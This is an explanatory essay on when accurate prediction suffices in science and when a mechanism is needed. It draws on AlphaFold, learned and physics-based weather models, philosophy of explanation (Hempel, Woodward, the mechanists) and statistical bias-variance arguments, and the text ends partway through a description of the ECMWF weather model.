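# When accurate prediction is enough in science, and when a mechanism is needed: the cases of weather models and AlphaFold

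## Predicting an outcome and explaining how it comes about

Scientists want to predict what will happen and to explain why. A model, meaning any set of rules or calculations that represents part of the world, can predict an outcome correctly without showing how it comes about. Two recent kinds of model have made this distinction matter in practice. Some neural networks now forecast the weather without solving the equations of the atmosphere, and AlphaFold, another neural network, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds.

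The difference is much older than computers. Babylonian astronomers recorded eclipses for centuries and found that they recur in cycles. The best known, which historians call the Saros, lasts 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. The Babylonians could use such cycles to time a lunar eclipse to within about an hour. They read eclipses as omens and had no geometrical account of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Science 2.0's *Why Greeks Were Theorists* discusses the historians Toulmin and Goodfield's argument that the Babylonians predicted very well but could not explain why their predictions worked, while the Greeks had theories but for a long time predicted rather badly. Babylonian timing of solar eclipses, however, did not improve over four centuries of surviving records, because the Moon's shadow crosses only part of the Earth and working out where it will fall takes geometry.

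### Three questions about one outcome

The eclipse case involves three separate questions. The prediction question is what will happen if things continue as they are, and we can use the cycle to answer it with a date. The mechanism question is how an eclipse happens. The Moon passes through the Earth's shadow, which a list of dates doesn't show. The what-if question is what would happen if something changed. The Moon's orbit is tilted about five degrees relative to the Earth's, so most full moons miss the shadow. Without the tilt, every full moon would bring an eclipse. Anyone who knows the geometry can work this out, but no one could work it out from the Babylonian records alone, because every eclipse in them happened with the tilt in place.

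A forecast may therefore answer the prediction question alone, and often nobody needs more. A priest preparing for an omen needed the date.

In this report, the end state is the outcome someone wants a model to predict, such as tomorrow's weather or a folded protein, not the process that leads to it. A mechanism consists of the parts of a system and their activities, organised so that they produce the outcome. A mechanistic explanation shows how they produce it. Philosophers have proposed other theories of explanation, but people who complain that a neural network "explains nothing" usually mean this kind. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a system from outside, such as swapping one amino acid in a protein for another. Watching the system run is not an intervention.

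Understanding is something people have, not models. A person understands eclipses if they grasp the explanation well enough to work out new cases, such as what would happen if the Moon's orbit were not tilted. Someone can use an accurate model every day without understanding anything about what it predicts.

A model is opaque when people can write down its calculations but cannot understand why they produce a given answer. Opacity and the lack of a mechanism are different faults, although they often occur together. The eclipse cycle is transparent, since anyone can count 223 lunar months, but it contains no mechanism.

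### Training, testing and calibration

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, often millions. To train one, developers feed in past cases with known outcomes, measure the error in the network's output, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers slightly to reduce that error. They repeat this until the error stops falling. Developers may build some knowledge of the subject into the design, but they do not have to specify how the outcome comes about.

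A network can fit its training cases closely and still fail on new ones, so developers test it on cases they kept out of the training. Protein researchers have an unusually strict form of this test, a contest held every two years called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) describes the procedure. Teams receive the amino-acid sequences of around 100 proteins while laboratories are still working out the shapes by experiment, so no team can train on the unpublished answers. Independent scientists then assess the predictions.

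A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days for which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. AlphaFold gives each part of a predicted protein a confidence score out of 100. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) compared these scores with the measured accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains, all newer than anything in the training data. On the line they fitted, a confidence of 90 corresponded to an accuracy score of about 89, though individual chains varied around the line. The confidence scores help a biologist decide which predictions to rely on, but they don't explain why a protein takes the shape it does.

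### Weather models and AlphaFold

For decades forecasters have relied on physics-based weather models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion step by step through time. These models include a simplified mechanism in which pressure differences move air, rising air cools, and water vapour condenses into cloud. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. The training data usually come from a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network produces a forecast for a few hours ahead, then uses it as the starting point for the next, repeating the process to cover several days. A ship's captain who wants to know tomorrow's wind may have no reason to care which kind of model predicted it. But a scientist may want to know how a storm would have developed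 over a warmer sea, and accuracy on ordinary forecasts is not enough to show whether a network can predict that correctly.

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of the chemistry of living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape on which its function depends. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but Jumper and colleagues at the London company DeepMind note that finding the shape of a single protein by experiment takes months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 shapes already found by experiment. AlphaFold 2 outperformed every rival at the CASP competition in 2020, and a public database now holds its predictions for some 200 million proteins.

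In *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* (2022), the crystallographer Helliwell described trying the new predictions on a sheep liver enzyme from Helliwell's doctoral project in the 1970s. The predictions fitted the old X-ray measurements well enough that they could have saved about a year of the doctorate. Helliwell treated the predicted shape as a hypothesis to check against the measurements, and this check did not involve how the enzyme folds.

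### A protein's fold and its folding

Structure prediction means predicting a protein's final three-dimensional shape, its fold, from its amino-acid sequence. Protein folding is the physical process by which the chain reaches that shape. "Fold" and "folding" are similar terms, and much of the argument about AlphaFold comes from confusing the two.

The problems of predicting a protein's shape and explaining how it folds both grew out of one experimental result. About 60 years ago, Christian Anfinsen and Edgar Haber showed that a purified enzyme, ribonuclease, can fold in salty water without help from the rest of the cell. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) points out that this means the sequence alone determines the shape. In principle, then, someone could calculate the shape from the sequence, but the result did not explain how the chain reaches that shape.

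In the 1960s, Cyrus Levinthal used a simple calculation to show why it is surprising that a protein chain reaches its folded shape at all. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025) gives a version for a small protein of 100 amino acids. Under simple assumptions, the chain has at least 3²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁵, possible arrangements. If it tried a new one every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, trying them all would take about 10⁸⁰ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet many real proteins fold within a thousandth of a second. The chain cannot be searching at random, so something in the physics must guide it.

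Biophysicists picture that guidance as a landscape. Each possible arrangement of the chain is a point on the map, and the height of the ground there is the arrangement's energy. A protein spends most of its time in the low places. *AlphaFold and Protein Folding* (Bowman, 2024) describes structure prediction as finding the lowest point, and the folding mechanism as the main path or paths down to it from the unfolded state. Predicting the lowest point correctly leaves the paths unknown. It also leaves out the other low places, which can matter because many proteins work by switching between shapes. AlphaFold usually gives only one of the many shapes a protein takes in nature, so "end state" is a slight simplification for proteins.

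Following an earlier proposal by the biophysicist Ken Dill and coworkers, Balasco and colleagues divide the protein-folding problem into three parts: what balance of forces makes the final shape stable, how the chain reaches that shape so quickly, and how to predict the shape from the sequence. They judge that AlphaFold and related programs have come close to solving only the third.

Chen and colleagues explain how a model can predict a protein's shape without showing how the protein folds. AlphaFold draws on patterns in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of shapes found by experiment. Physical interactions had already folded every protein in that archive before its shape was recorded. Chen and colleagues compare the result to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why."

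The gap between predicting a protein's structure and explaining it shows up when someone asks what would happen if the sequence changed. Balasco and colleagues gave AlphaFold altered sequences of Gbeta1, a small, well-studied protein, with up to eight changes at once. Earlier laboratory work had shown that each of these changes alone could destroy the protein's structure, yet AlphaFold still predicted a shape close to the normal one. This is stronger evidence of the gap than the more common observation that AlphaFold predicts the same shape before and after a single mutation. Bowman notes that experimenters also often see no difference in shape between a mutant and the original, so an unchanged prediction may be correct. The Gbeta1 prediction was wrong because the altered chain should have had no stable fold.

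### Did AlphaFold solve the protein folding problem?

In November 2020, DeepMind announced its CASP result as a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge. The announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), defined the protein folding problem as working out what shapes proteins fold into. By that definition, the claim was close to the truth. AlphaFold had matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the contest's proteins, and Andriy Kryshtafovych, a CASP organiser, called the problem "largely solved for single proteins."

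Within weeks, though, a commentator in the magazine Chemistry World argued that the challenge since Anfinsen had been to find the rules of folding and predict the path, and that AlphaFold "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it." The commentator added that how the program gets from sequence to structure remains a black box, but thought this mattered little for practical purposes, since even a good guess at a structure is valuable. In their 2021 paper, Jumper and colleagues described their subject more narrowly, as "the structure prediction component" of the folding problem.

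The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry revived talk of solving a 50-year-old problem. Half of the prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, and the formal citation reads only "for protein structure prediction." The 50-year-old problem appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' press release, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), which describes it as "predicting proteins' complex structures." The Academy thus credited them with predicting the final structure. The objections in Chemistry World and by Chen and colleagues predate the prize and are compatible with what the Academy wrote. Coverage of the award repeated their reservation. The Hindu's *Tools to design proteins, predict structure win 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) includes a remark by the pharmaceutical researcher Derek Lowe that if God had set the folding problem to teach people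 molecular interactions from first principles, "we cheated."

So far, the disagreement is mostly about what "the protein folding problem" means, and it continues. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, states that AlphaFold "has addressed the problem of protein folding." *Proteins Inside the HSP60/HSP10 Fold Under a Constant Electric Field*, also from 2026, states that the problem "remains far from solved," but there the problem is why and how the sequence determines the structure.

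Researchers agree less on whether even structure prediction should be called "solved." Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) said it should in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*. Two years later Bowman, writing alone, called the word dangerous because it could discourage investment in the remaining work, such as on large assemblies of molecules. Bowman compared progress so far to the first commercial airline flight, which carried a single passenger from St. Petersburg, Florida, to nearby Tampa in 1914.

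The larger disagreement is over how much the missing mechanism matters. Chen and colleagues accept that a predicted structure may be enough for a project that needs only the structure. They still want a physical explanation, and their main argument is historical. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Kepler found the pattern in the records, and Newton explained the pattern with a theory that applied far beyond planets. Chen and colleagues think AlphaFold is at Kepler's stage and a physical theory of folding is within reach. Their examples are suggestive, but in all of them someone did find a theory, so the examples cannot show that every good pattern has a compact theory behind it.

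Disease research gives a more practical reason to study how proteins fold. In *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?* (McDonough, 2024), the Harvard researcher Nazim Bouatta points out that many neurodegenerative diseases are linked to misfolded proteins, and that drug discovery requires knowing why they misfold. A correct picture of a protein's healthy shape does not explain this. Researchers also have to know how the chain reaches that shape and what would make it fold differently.

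## Why accurate prediction and explanation can come apart

Philosophers debated how prediction relates to explanation long before AlphaFold. Most now reject the view, common in the mid-twentieth century, that explaining an event and predicting it are the same reasoning carried out at different times. On that view, a properly scientific prediction already contains an explanation. Statisticians have their own reasons for treating prediction and explanation as separate goals.

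### Explanation as prediction after the event

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave this view its best-known form. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops a little, then rises quickly. The glass tube warms first and expands, giving the mercury more room, so the column drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises. This explanation contains statements about the particular circumstances, such as the glass tube and the hot water, and general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they logically imply that the column will drop and then rise.

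Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the explanatory statements. Those statements must include general laws that the derivation needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Hempel and Oppenheim require truth, not just strong evidence, because otherwise an account could be a correct explanation and then stop being one when new evidence came in.

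None of these conditions depends on when anyone carries out the derivation. The same derivation from the laws explains the drop in the mercury if a physicist carries it out after seeing the drop, and predicts it if she carries it out beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form, and that the difference between them is "of a pragmatic character." Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted its strict consequence that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. For example, they regarded a tyre blowout at high speed as an incomplete explanation of why a car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

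The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives two reasons why Hempel tied explanation so closely to prediction. He thought that people understand why something happened when they see that, given the circumstances and the laws, they should have expected it. He also did not want to take the idea of a cause for granted and, like other empiricists of the time, hoped to account for causes in terms of regularities, patterns in which events of one kind always follow events of another. Most of the problems for the symmetry thesis came from cases where a regularity and a cause are not the same thing.

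### The barometer, the flagpole and the paresis patient

Hempel later split the symmetry thesis into two claims. The first is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. The second is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, which he came to treat as an open question. Critics produced counterexamples to both claims.

The barometer is the standard example of prediction without explanation. When a barometer reading falls sharply, a storm often follows. Suppose it is a law that a storm always follows. Then anyone can derive the storm from the falling reading. This derivation is an excellent forecast and meets all four of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for explanation, but the falling reading does not explain the storm, because changes in the atmosphere cause both. Similarly, sailors before Newton could time high water by the position and phase of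 the Moon, but they did not know how the Moon was connected to the tides.

In an example philosophers usually credit to Sylvain Bromberger, a ten-metre flagpole on level ground casts a shadow about 17.3 metres long when the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, anyone who knows the Sun's angle can calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions treat the two calculations alike, but only the first explains its result, since the shadow is not the reason the pole is ten metres tall.

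The order of events raises the same difficulty. An astronomer can use the laws of motion to derive tonight's eclipse from the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon last week or next week. Hardly anyone would accept next week's positions as an explanation, but the four conditions allow them. Hempel considered adding a rule about the order of events and decided against it.

Hempel responded by questioning the intuition that explanation has a direction. People tend to think that a pendulum's length explains how long it takes to swing, and not the reverse, because they can change the length at will and the timing follows. Hempel pointed out that they can also change the timing at will, by changing the length, and that in any one place neither can change without the other. But moving the pendulum can change its timing without changing its length. A one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to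 swing back and forth on Earth, and would take about five on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong. Changing only the length, however, always changes the timing, so the intuition about direction seems to follow a real difference.

A derivation that runs in the right direction can still cite something irrelevant. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not. The prediction is certain to come true, but the pills don't explain why, because Jones would not become pregnant without them either.

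Michael Scriven used paresis to argue against the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose earlier syphilis went untreated, so untreated syphilis explains why a patient has it. But in the figures philosophers use for this example, only about a quarter of untreated patients develop paresis. The best forecast for any one of them is therefore that paresis will not develop. That forecast is wrong for the patients who do develop it, even though untreated syphilis explains their illness.

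Philosophers disagree more about syphilis and paresis than about the barometer. Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 theory covered only laws without exceptions. When Hempel extended it to statistical laws, he required an explanation to make its outcome highly probable. He therefore denied that syphilis alone explains paresis, since the chance of paresis is only 25%. He argued that buying a ticket does not explain winning a sweepstake, even though nobody can win without one. Salmon held instead that a factor can help to explain an outcome by changing its probability, even if the probability stays low. In *Probable Explanation* (1976), Mellor agreed with Hempel that an explanation must make its outcome highly probable, but accepted most of Salmon's and Richard Jeffrey's criticisms. One of Mellor's examples is getting at least one tail in ten tosses of a coin. With a fair coin the chance of this is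 1,023 in 1,024, and for Mellor that high chance explains the result. The chance must belong to the coin, since people's expectations do not explain how coins land.

Part of this dispute goes away if we specify what the explanation should account for. Untreated syphilis explains why this patient has paresis when a neighbour who never had syphilis does not, but it doesn't explain why this patient has paresis when another patient with untreated syphilis does not. Hempel was asking the second, harder question, and nobody can answer it in this example.

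Some philosophers continued to defend the symmetry thesis. Angel, in *Explanation and Prediction*, called the reaction against it by Scriven and others "a retrograde movement," and Suchting, in *Deductive Explanation and Prediction Revisited*, reformulated the thesis to avoid some of the criticisms. But a reformulation has to deal with the barometer and flagpole counterexamples, and the simplest way is to bring causes back into the theory, as most later theories of explanation have done.

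### Mechanisms

The philosophers known as the "new mechanists" started from biology, which has few laws without exceptions but many explanations. In an influential 2000 definition, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one (quoted in López-Rubio and Ratti, *Data Science and Molecular Biology*). The entities are the parts, and their activities include binding to each other and pushing each other away.

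To explain a nerve impulse, for example, a biologist describes the cell membrane, the channels that run through it and the charged atoms on either side. The biologist also has to say in what order the channels open and close, and how each step causes the next, because the same parts arranged differently would not produce an impulse.

This account easily handles the barometer and flagpole cases. A description of how a storm forms would include moist air rising and cooling, but not a barometer, because a barometer doesn't affect the air. A flagpole causes a shadow by blocking sunlight, but the shadow has no effect on the pole.

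Mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a dispute over the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse. The original model included the opening and closing of membrane channels but did not specify which molecules open and close them, or how. Craver therefore calls it a "mechanism sketch" and thinks it falls short of a full explanation. Critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation. Other philosophers doubt that all explanations in biology describe mechanisms, citing some that rely on the overall shape of a network or on mathematics.

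Researchers can also know that something causes an effect without knowing the mechanism. In a randomised trial, they give a drug to some patients, chosen at random, and a dummy pill to the rest. If more of the treated patients recover, the researchers have good evidence that the drug causes recovery, but they may still have no idea how it works.

### What-if questions

James Woodward built a theory of causes and explanations around experiments of this kind. In his theory, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. The intervention must not affect E by any route that bypasses C. Random assignment by coin toss in a drug trial is a good intervention because the toss affects a patient's recovery only by deciding whether the patient gets the drug.

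According to Woodward, an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions." It needs a general relationship, E = f(C), and the actual value of C, which together give the actual value of E. This resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme, but Woodward also requires the relationship to give the right value of E when someone intervenes to set C to other values.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire as an illustration. The strength of the field at distance r is

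E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. A physicist can derive this formula from Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two charges. According to the formula, the field halves if the distance doubles. With Coulomb's law the physicist can also work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a sheet. Painting the wire would change nothing, so its colour has no place in the explanation. Salmon's pills drop out for the same reason, because Jones would not become pregnant without them either.

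Some relationships hold under a wider range of interventions than others, a property Woodward calls invariance. Under Hooke's law, a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched, but this holds only until the spring deforms or breaks. Newton's law of gravity holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, though it fails where the effects of general relativity become important. A relationship can explain something without holding everywhere, but we can use it to answer what-if questions only within the range where it holds.

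Woodward's theory therefore requires less of an explanation than the mechanists do. A successful drug trial gives researchers the answer to one what-if question but not the mechanism. Someone who knows the mechanism can usually answer many such questions, including some that no one has tested. Darden and Craver use this ability as a test of a good mechanistic explanation, which should let a biologist say what would happen if a part worked differently or broke. Balasco and colleagues posed what-if questions of this type when they gave AlphaFold altered Gbeta1 sequences, and its predictions were wrong.

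### Understanding

Mechanists and Woodward are mainly concerned with what an explanation contains. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks asked in 2005 what a scientist must be able to do with a theory to understand a phenomenon. In their view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it that is intelligible to them and passes the usual tests of evidence and logic. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see, in general terms, what follows from it without doing the exact calculations.

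In the theory of gases, a gas consists of molecules that fly about and hit the walls of their container. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A student can see this without calculating anything. De Regt and Dieks contrast such a theory with an oracle whose predictions always come true. The oracle would not give scientists what they want from a theory, because they could not grasp how its predictions arise or develop a feel for what to expect in a new situation.

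On this account, understanding depends on the people as well as on the theory. A theory may be intelligible only to a trained physicist, and scientists may find obvious what their predecessors found baffling. Critics can reasonably worry that this makes understanding too easy to claim, since a person can have a strong feel for a theory that is wrong. De Regt and Dieks answer that intelligibility is only one requirement and that the theory must still fit the evidence.

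López-Rubio and Ratti adapt de Regt's idea to molecular biology. Craver had remarked that a complete description of a mechanism would contain so many factors that it would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings." López-Rubio and Ratti argue that biologists can turn a model into a mechanistic explanation only if they can follow how its parts fit together, and that people can keep track of only so many parts. Because machine-learning models often predict better when they include more variables, López-Rubio and Ratti infer that better prediction in such models necessarily makes mechanistic explanation harder.

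The claim that prediction and explanation necessarily diverge seems too strong. The laws of motion improved both for eclipses, because a few bodies and one force account for nearly everything that happens. The claim is more convincing for diseases such as cancer, where hundreds of genes may each make a small difference. Philosophers also disagree about whether people could gain understanding from a large neural network.

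### Forecasts, explanations and new predictions

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin argued that forecasting is a craft, one of the useful applications of science, and that the central aim of science is to make sense of what happens. Scientists do this with ideas about what is natural and what needs explaining. Aristotle's followers thought that a moving cart needs something to keep it moving, whereas Newton thought that steady motion in a straight line needs no explanation and only changes in motion do. This changed what people found intelligible, and a list of successful forecasts would not describe that change. Toulmin also noted that Darwin's theory explains how species arise, although no one has used it to forecast a new one.

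Heather Douglas thought philosophers had taken this separation too far. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), Douglas argued that explanations are valuable largely because they help people think of new predictions to test. Without such tests, scientists could not distinguish a good explanation from one that merely feels satisfying. This view does not revive the symmetry thesis, because a prediction need not explain anything and an explanation need not have predicted the event it explains. But an explanation should lead to predictions about something else. In the paresis case, untreated syphilis is a poor basis for predicting which patients will develop paresis, but a doctor who knows the connection can predict that patients who receive penicillin early will not develop it.

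Gunners knew from experience that a cannon fires furthest when it points 45 degrees above the horizontal. Galileo derived this from laws of motion. He also used those laws to show that shots at angles equally far above and below 45 degrees, such as 40 and 50, travel the same distance, which perhaps no one had observed.

The barometer is philosophers' favourite example of something that predicts the weather without explaining it, but it was itself the product of an explanation. Galileo's pupil Torricelli proposed that a suction pump cannot raise water more than about 34 feet because the weight of the air pressing on the well can only support a column of that height. Mercury is about 14 times as dense as water, so the air should support a column of mercury only about a fourteenth as high, or a little under two and a half feet. An experiment with a tube of mercury, the first barometer, confirmed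 this. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it. A few years later Pascal's brother-in-law carried a tube of mercury up the Puy de Dôme, a French volcano, and found that it was.

Douglas's argument needs one qualification when an explanation is compared with a modern predictive model, because a learned weather model also produces new predictions, several times a day. But Torricelli could predict a kind of observation that no one had yet recorded, which he could not have done from a list of pump measurements alone.

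Prediction can help explanation too. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, points out that a purely predictive model can serve as a benchmark for a theory. If the model forecasts much better than the best available theory, the data contain patterns that the theory doesn't account for. If the two do about equally well, there may be little left in those data to explain. Shmueli thinks many researchers neglect this use of prediction. Shmueli and a colleague had earlier searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals. They found only 52 empirical papers that made claims about prediction, and only seven of those built or tested a predictive model properly.

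### How a false model can predict better than a true one

The predictors discussed so far contain no explanation. Statisticians have also shown that even when researchers know the correct form of a relationship, a model with the wrong form can give better predictions.

Suppose that an outcome Y equals f(x) plus random noise, where x stands for the measurements that go into the prediction and f is the true relationship. A researcher estimates f from a sample of data and gets f̂. The error on a new case is Y − f̂(x), and it has three parts. The noise in the new case contributes one part. Another is the bias, the gap between the true f(x) and the average estimate that the researcher would get over many samples. The remaining part is the gap between that average and the estimate from the one sample the researcher actually has. If we square the total error and average it, the products of different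 parts vanish, because the noise and the sampling gap each average to zero and are independent of each other. This leaves

expected prediction error = noise variance + bias² + estimation variance.

No model can reduce the noise. Shmueli explains that researchers who want to test a theory try to keep the bias small, because they want a model that matches the real relationship. Researchers who only want good predictions try to minimise the sum of squared bias and estimation variance. They can predict better by accepting some bias if the estimation variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

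A small example shows how this works. Let the true relationship be

Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise,

where β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers that the researcher has to estimate. Assume that x₁ and x₂ each average zero with a variance of one, that they are uncorrelated, and that the new cases have the same x values as the n observations in the sample. Statisticians call this last assumption a fixed design. Let the noise variance be 4 and β₂ be 0.3.

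The true model has no bias, but the researcher must estimate two coefficients, and each estimate adds the noise variance divided by n, or 4/n, to the average squared error. The false model leaves out x₂, which removes one of these 4/n terms, but every prediction is off by 0.3 times x₂, which adds an average squared bias of 0.3², or 0.09. Leaving out x₂ therefore improves the predictions whenever 0.09 is less than 4/n. In general, dropping such a predictor helps when its squared coefficient is smaller than the noise variance divided by the number of observations.

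| Model and sample size | Noise variance | Squared bias | Estimation variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, 25 observations | 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| False model, 25 observations | 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 4.25 |
| True model, 100 observations | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 4.08 |
| False model, 100 observations | 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4.13 |

With 25 observations, leaving out x₂ adds 0.09 to the average error and removes 0.16, so the false model predicts better. With 100 observations, it still adds 0.09 but removes only 0.04, so the true model predicts better. The true model becomes the better predictor at 45 observations. The differences are small because noise makes up most of the error, and they are averages, so the true model will sometimes predict better even in a small sample.

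With 25 observations, the false model predicts better because there are too few data to estimate β₂ well. The typical error in the estimate is 0.4, which is larger than β₂. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate will have the wrong sign in about 23% of samples. Leaving out x₂ therefore adds less error to the predictions, on average, than including it with such an unreliable estimate of its effect.

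According to Shmueli, leaving out a real influence tends to improve prediction when the data are noisy, when the influence is weak or varies little, when the sample is small, and when the predictors are strongly correlated. Correlation matters because the remaining predictors can partly substitute for the missing one. If x₁ and x₂ in the example had a correlation of 0.8, leaving out x₂ would add an average squared bias of only about 0.03, and the false model would predict better even with 100 observations.

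The false model omits x₂, so it would attribute some of x₂'s effect to x₁. On average, its estimated coefficient for x₁ would be too large by 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. It still forecasts better than the true model as long as x₁ and x₂ keep moving together. But suppose that both are causes of Y, and someone raises x₁ by one unit while holding x₂ fixed. The false model would overstate the effect on Y by 0.24. It would also imply that raising x₂ alone does nothing, when in fact this raises Y by 0.3 per unit.

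With enough data, though, a complicated model can predict better than a simple one, because the estimation variance becomes small and the model can pick up weak patterns that the simple one misses. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued for treating the process that produces the data as unknown, letting an algorithm find any function, however complicated, that predicts well, and judging it by its accuracy on new cases. He estimated that 98% of statisticians instead began by assuming a formula for how nature produces the data and then drew conclusions from it. Breiman warned that if the formula matched nature poorly, the conclusions would be about the formula and not about nature.

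Breiman also pointed out that a researcher who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 possible variables has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and that often many of these sets predict almost equally well. Because the sets contain different variables, they suggest different accounts of what matters. The researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone which account, if any, is right.

### What happens if someone forces the needle down

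A good forecast does not establish what an intervention would do, as a numerical example with a barometer shows. Suppose storms occur on 20% of days in some town, and the barometer falls before 90% of storms and on 5% of days without a storm.

Out of 1,000 days, 200 have storms, and the barometer falls before 180 of them. It also falls on 40 of the 800 days without a storm. A storm therefore follows 180 of the 220 falls, or about 82%. When the barometer does not fall, the chance of a storm is 20 in 780, or less than 3%. Someone who forecasts a storm whenever the barometer falls, and no storm otherwise, will be right on 940 days, compared with 800 for someone who never forecasts a storm.

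Now suppose that someone opens the case each morning and forces the needle down. The needle has no effect on the weather, so the chance of a storm stays at 20%. The forecaster's rule now predicts a storm every day and is right on only 20% of days. The 82% figure holds only when the atmosphere makes the needle fall.

More days of the same records would not reveal this, because a second town where falling needles really do cause storms could have records that look just like the first town's over the years. In that town, the needle would fall on 22% of days, a storm would follow 82% of the falls, and storms would be rare on other days. The same forecasting rule would score just as well. But forcing the needle down there would raise the chance of a storm from 20% to 82%.

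Records of more than two quantities can sometimes help show what causes what. Across many flagpoles and times of day, the height of a pole is unrelated to the angle of the Sun, but the length of the shadow is related to both. This suggests that height and angle are separate causes of the shadow. Woodward has argued that such patterns of independence are part of what gives causes a direction, as well as evidence for that direction. Elliott and Lange dispute this in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*. The patterns are useful whoever is right, but only when people have measured the relevant quantities. In the two towns, where people have recorded only needles and storms, the surest way to find out whether the needle affects the storms is to force it down on randomly chosen days and count the storms.

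## How weather models and AlphaFold reach their answers

How far anyone can trust a model on a what-if question depends partly on what it calculates and what data its developers used. A physics-based weather model calculates each change in the air from the forces and heat that cause it. AlphaFold and the learned weather model GraphCast use numbers fitted to past cases, but those cases came from laboratory experiments and physics-based programs.

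### A physics-based weather model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres across, in 137 layers.

A forecast needs a starting state, which is an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in every box. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only some of this, so forecasters combine the measurements with the most recent short forecast. Suppose the short forecast gives 10°C for some place, with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with a typical error of 0.5°C. Weighting each value by one over the square of its typical error gives the thermometer four times the weight of the forecast, so the best estimate is 11.6°C.

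ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does something similar for the whole atmosphere. It searches for a starting state from which a short run of the weather model passes as close as possible to all the measurements taken over several hours, without departing too far from the previous forecast. The model's equations help fill gaps in the measurements. If satellites show moisture moving across an ocean, for example, the search can correct winds that nobody measured. Forecasters call the resulting starting state an analysis.

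The IFS then steps the equations of motion, mass, heat and moisture forward in time. In simplified form, the equation for the eastward wind u is

du/dt = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + fv + F,

where ρ is the density of the air, p its pressure, x the distance eastward, v the northward wind and F friction. The number f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. If the pressure falls by one hectopascal, about a thousandth of its normal value at sea level, over 100 kilometres, the first term speeds the air up by about half a metre per second every ten minutes. As the air speeds up, the Earth's rotation deflects it more strongly. At a latitude of 45 degrees the two effects balance at about 8 metres per second, and the wind then blows along the lines of equal pressure instead of across them.

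The other equations work in a similar way. If more air flows into a column than out of it, the pressure at the bottom rises. When water vapour condenses, it warms the air around it. The program calculates the state of the atmosphere a few minutes ahead, then repeats the calculation from that new state. A ten-day forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

A box 9 kilometres across is too large to represent a single shower cloud, which may be only a kilometre or two wide. The IFS instead estimates the effects of these clouds with a formula called a convection scheme. The formula uses the average temperature and humidity of the boxes in a column to estimate how much air rises in showers, how much heat it carries and how much rain falls. Scientists base the form of the formula on physical reasoning, but they adjust its constants until the results match observations. Other formulas estimate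 the effects of turbulence near the ground and other small processes.

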